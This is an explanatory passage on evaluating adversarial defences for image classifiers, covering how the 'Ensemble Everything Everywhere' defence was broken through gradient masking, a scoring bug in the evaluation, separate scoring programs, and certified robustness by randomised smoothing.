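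The evaluators trained the defence with its authors' released code and attacked 100 test images from each collection at ε = 8 grey levels. Because the defence is random, they scored every attack ten times and averaged the results. They also attacked images that the model had got wrong at first, since it might get them right on another run. Each attack in the table adds to the one above it, starting from PGD:

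| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack. The evaluators think that its many steps helped it cope with the randomness.

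The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from a transfer attack, which lowered accuracy by 21 points. The evaluators replaced CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' scores, computed adversarial examples on that version and tried them on the real defence. The averaged version was easier to attack, which could have meant either that CrossMax made the model robust or that it masked the gradient. If CrossMax had provided real robustness, the adversarial examples should have failed once it was back in place. Many of them worked, so CrossMax had been masking the gradient.

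Averaging over the random draws then lowered accuracy by another 5 points. The last improvements used up to 400 additional steps, up to 100 draws per step and a margin loss in place of cross-entropy. The evaluators report only the combined effect of these last improvements, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

The second attack used APGD, also without CrossMax and with 100 draws per step. It began with a limit of 24 grey levels for the first 30% of its steps, lowered this to 16 for the next 30% and used the true limit of 8 for the rest. A wider limit at the start makes it easier to find a promising direction, and only the final image has to be within the true limit. APGD includes this option, but it is off by default. With 1,000 steps, this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%. In an ablation on 32 images, using more than 100 draws gave no consistent gain.

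With 100 images, the difference between 11% and 14% is only three images, which could easily be chance. The fall from 62% to about 11% is far too large to be chance. The 11% is still only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it.

The evaluators used only existing methods. They think breaking a defence no longer takes new research ideas, only careful application of known techniques until one works or all have failed. That makes the job a natural one to automate. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark from March 2025, tested whether AI agents could break published defences on their own, and the best agent succeeded on 21% of the real-world defences. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, so that figure is out of date. An agent's failure to break a defence, like any other failed attack, would still not show that the defence is robust.

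### Gradients that look right

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* shows that a model with interpretable gradients need not be robust, although many robust models have them. Part of the case for the defence was that following the gradient towards "cat" from a blank image, with no limit on the total change, produced cat-like features, as it often does in robust models. This also suggested that the attack could make progress, which seemed to rule out masking. But an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients and low robustness, and an attack that makes progress over large distances may still get stuck within 8 grey levels.

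This matters for newer methods that try to judge robustness without attacking the model. Wang and colleagues compute edge maps of an image and of the model's gradient, then measure how well the two maps overlap. Their score requires one gradient per image, and ranking 14 models using ten images takes about 18 seconds. The score matched attack results on which model was more robust in 83.7% of the pairs they compared, while guessing would match in 50%.

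They present the score as a first screening before proper attacks, which seems the right use for it, because a masked model with well-organised gradients could score highly. The disagreements between the score and PGD may be the most useful part of the result. PGD ranked one model first in a group of seven, while the new score usually ranked it fifth. Either the score or PGD is wrong about that model, and a stronger attack might show which.

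### The attackers' own error

The first version of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" evaluation contained incorrect results. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. A pixel that started at 120 could move to 128 in the first stage, 136 in the second and 200 in the tenth. The perturbations were up to ten times larger than allowed, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Fort, one of the defence's authors, found the bug. The corrected version also includes results from a second team that had been evaluating the defence at the same time.

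The evaluators now recommend splitting the work between two programs. The first runs the attack and saves the finished images. The second shares no code with the first. It loads the saved images, the original data and the unmodified defence, and does nothing but score the result. It should check three things:

- Every saved image lies within the limit, measured from the original in the data set.
- The real defence is in place, including any part that the attack removed or replaced.
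- The random choices are new ones.

The first check would have caught the error immediately, because the second program has no access to the intermediate images that caused it. If the images are saved as 8-bit files, the same program can also confirm that the attack still works after saving and reloading. The check is as useful to defenders as to attackers, since a claim to have broken a defence deserves the same scrutiny as a claim of robustness. A claimed break is also much easier to settle, because anyone can rerun the scoring program on the saved images.

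### What a certificate adds

Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Failed attacks can't prove this, however many are tried. A certificate can, because it covers every change within the limit, including those made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. Gradient masking therefore can't inflate certified robustness.

Randomised smoothing shows what such a guarantee looks like. The classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes a vote. If one class would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

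σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this gives 0.58 on the 0 to 1 scale. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, it covers every attack that changes each value by at most 0.58/√3,072, or about 2.7 grey levels. The classifier can only estimate p from a sample, often of 1,000 copies or more, so the guarantee comes with a small, stated probability of error.

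An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof may be too loose to cover it. Yadav and colleagues wanted to prove that some kernel machines are more robust than neural networks, but certification is hard for both, so they used repeated attacks to search for the smallest change that fooled each model. The distances they found are upper bounds on the true minimum, so a better attack could shrink them and perhaps change the ranking.

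The proof also covers only the type of change it was written for and the exact procedure it describes. With randomised smoothing, that procedure is the vote over noisy copies of the image, so the guarantee doesn't apply if someone runs the same network only once per image to save time.
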